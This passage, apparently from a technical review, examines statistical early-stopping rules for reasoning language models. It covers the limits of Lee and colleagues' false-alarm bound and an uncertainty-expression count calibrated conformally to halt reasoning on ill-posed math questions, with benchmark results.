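The guarantee covers false alarms about the signal's movement, not wrong answers. If a model repeats the same wrong answer eight times, stability does rise, and the rule can stop on that answer without a false alarm. Lee and colleagues state this limit, and their appendix reports the resulting losses. At $\alpha = 0.1$, answering early lost an average of 26% of all questions, and at $\alpha = 0.01$ it lost 13%. Across 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the loss at $\alpha = 0.01$ ranged from 7% to 25%, so none met a 5% target.

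The paper argues that $\alpha$ keeps its meaning across models and datasets. This is true of the false-alarm bound, but not of the share of lost questions, which ranged from 16% to 41% at $\alpha = 0.1$. The bound also assumes that the signal isn't rising, but stability usually rises as a model settles on an answer. For rising signals, the paper offers a weaker bound of $\alpha$ times a constant. The constants measured for early answers were between 158 and 1,118, so even at $\alpha = 0.01$ this bound is above 1 and therefore uninformative.

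The rule can still make good use of a limited token budget. When it could either answer early or give up, it reached 57.4% accuracy with half the tokens, compared with at most 44.1% for Conformal Thinking using any of three signals. Full reasoning reached 72.6%. Conformal Thinking had only 50 calibration questions, so its wide safety margin probably explains some of the gap between the two methods. An operator with labelled questions could also use Learn-then-Test to certify $\alpha$, which would give a limit on lost answers.

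### Counting expressions of uncertainty

Some questions have no right answer because they leave out necessary information, and models often reason about them at length. *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (Xie, Wang et al., 2026) presents a rule meant to stop reasoning on such questions while limiting how often it stops reasoning on well-posed ones. When the rule stops the model, the service can decline to answer or ask the user to clarify.

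The signal is how often the trace contains any of 102 expressions, such as "impossible to determine". The researchers found these expressions by comparing traces on complete school arithmetic problems with traces on the same problems with some information missing. Every 250 tokens, the software divides the number of these expressions so far by the number of tokens so far.

The model writes a trace for each of $n$ well-posed questions, and the software records the highest value in each trace. The threshold is the $k$-th smallest of these maxima, with $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$. With 99 questions and $\alpha = 0.05$, the threshold is the 95th smallest maximum. If a new well-posed question comes from the same source, its maximum is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it exceeds the threshold at most 5% of the time. This bound covers all the repeated checks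 in a trace because it applies to the trace's maximum. The calibration questions must be known to be well posed, but they don't need an answer key.

The researchers also ran this procedure using either trace length or DEER's confidence score as the signal. They calibrated every version on GSM8K and tested it on four sets of mathematics problems. Each cell of the table gives the share of well-posed questions stopped by mistake, then the share of ill-posed questions stopped correctly, averaged over 12 models.

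| Signal | GSM-MC | UMWP | MiP | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace length | 4.5%, 32% | 0.6%, 9% | 20.7%, 62% | 12.9%, 40% |
| DEER's confidence | 5.1%, 37% | 2.1%, 19% | 16.7%, 62% | 20.2%, 53% |
| Expressions of uncertainty | 5.4%, 71% | 5.5%, 49% | 3.2%, 73% | 2.6%, 75% |

On GSM-MC, which draws on GSM8K problems, all three signals wrongly stopped reasoning on about 5% of well-posed questions. On MiP and MMLU, the confidence threshold did so three to four times as often, while the counts of uncertain expressions stayed reliable. The hidden-state classifier transferred even less well than the confidence threshold, and with Qwen3-14B it wrongly stopped reasoning on about 40% of the well-posed questions in both sets.

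Counting expressions of doubt saved between 41% and 70% of the tokens on ill-posed questions, depending on the benchmark. It did worst on UMWP, where many traces ended before the first check at 250 tokens. The rule limits how often the model stops on a well-posed question, but it doesn't limit how often the model's answers are wrong. It works only if the trace contains expressions of doubt, and it requires the full text of the trace but no token probabilities.
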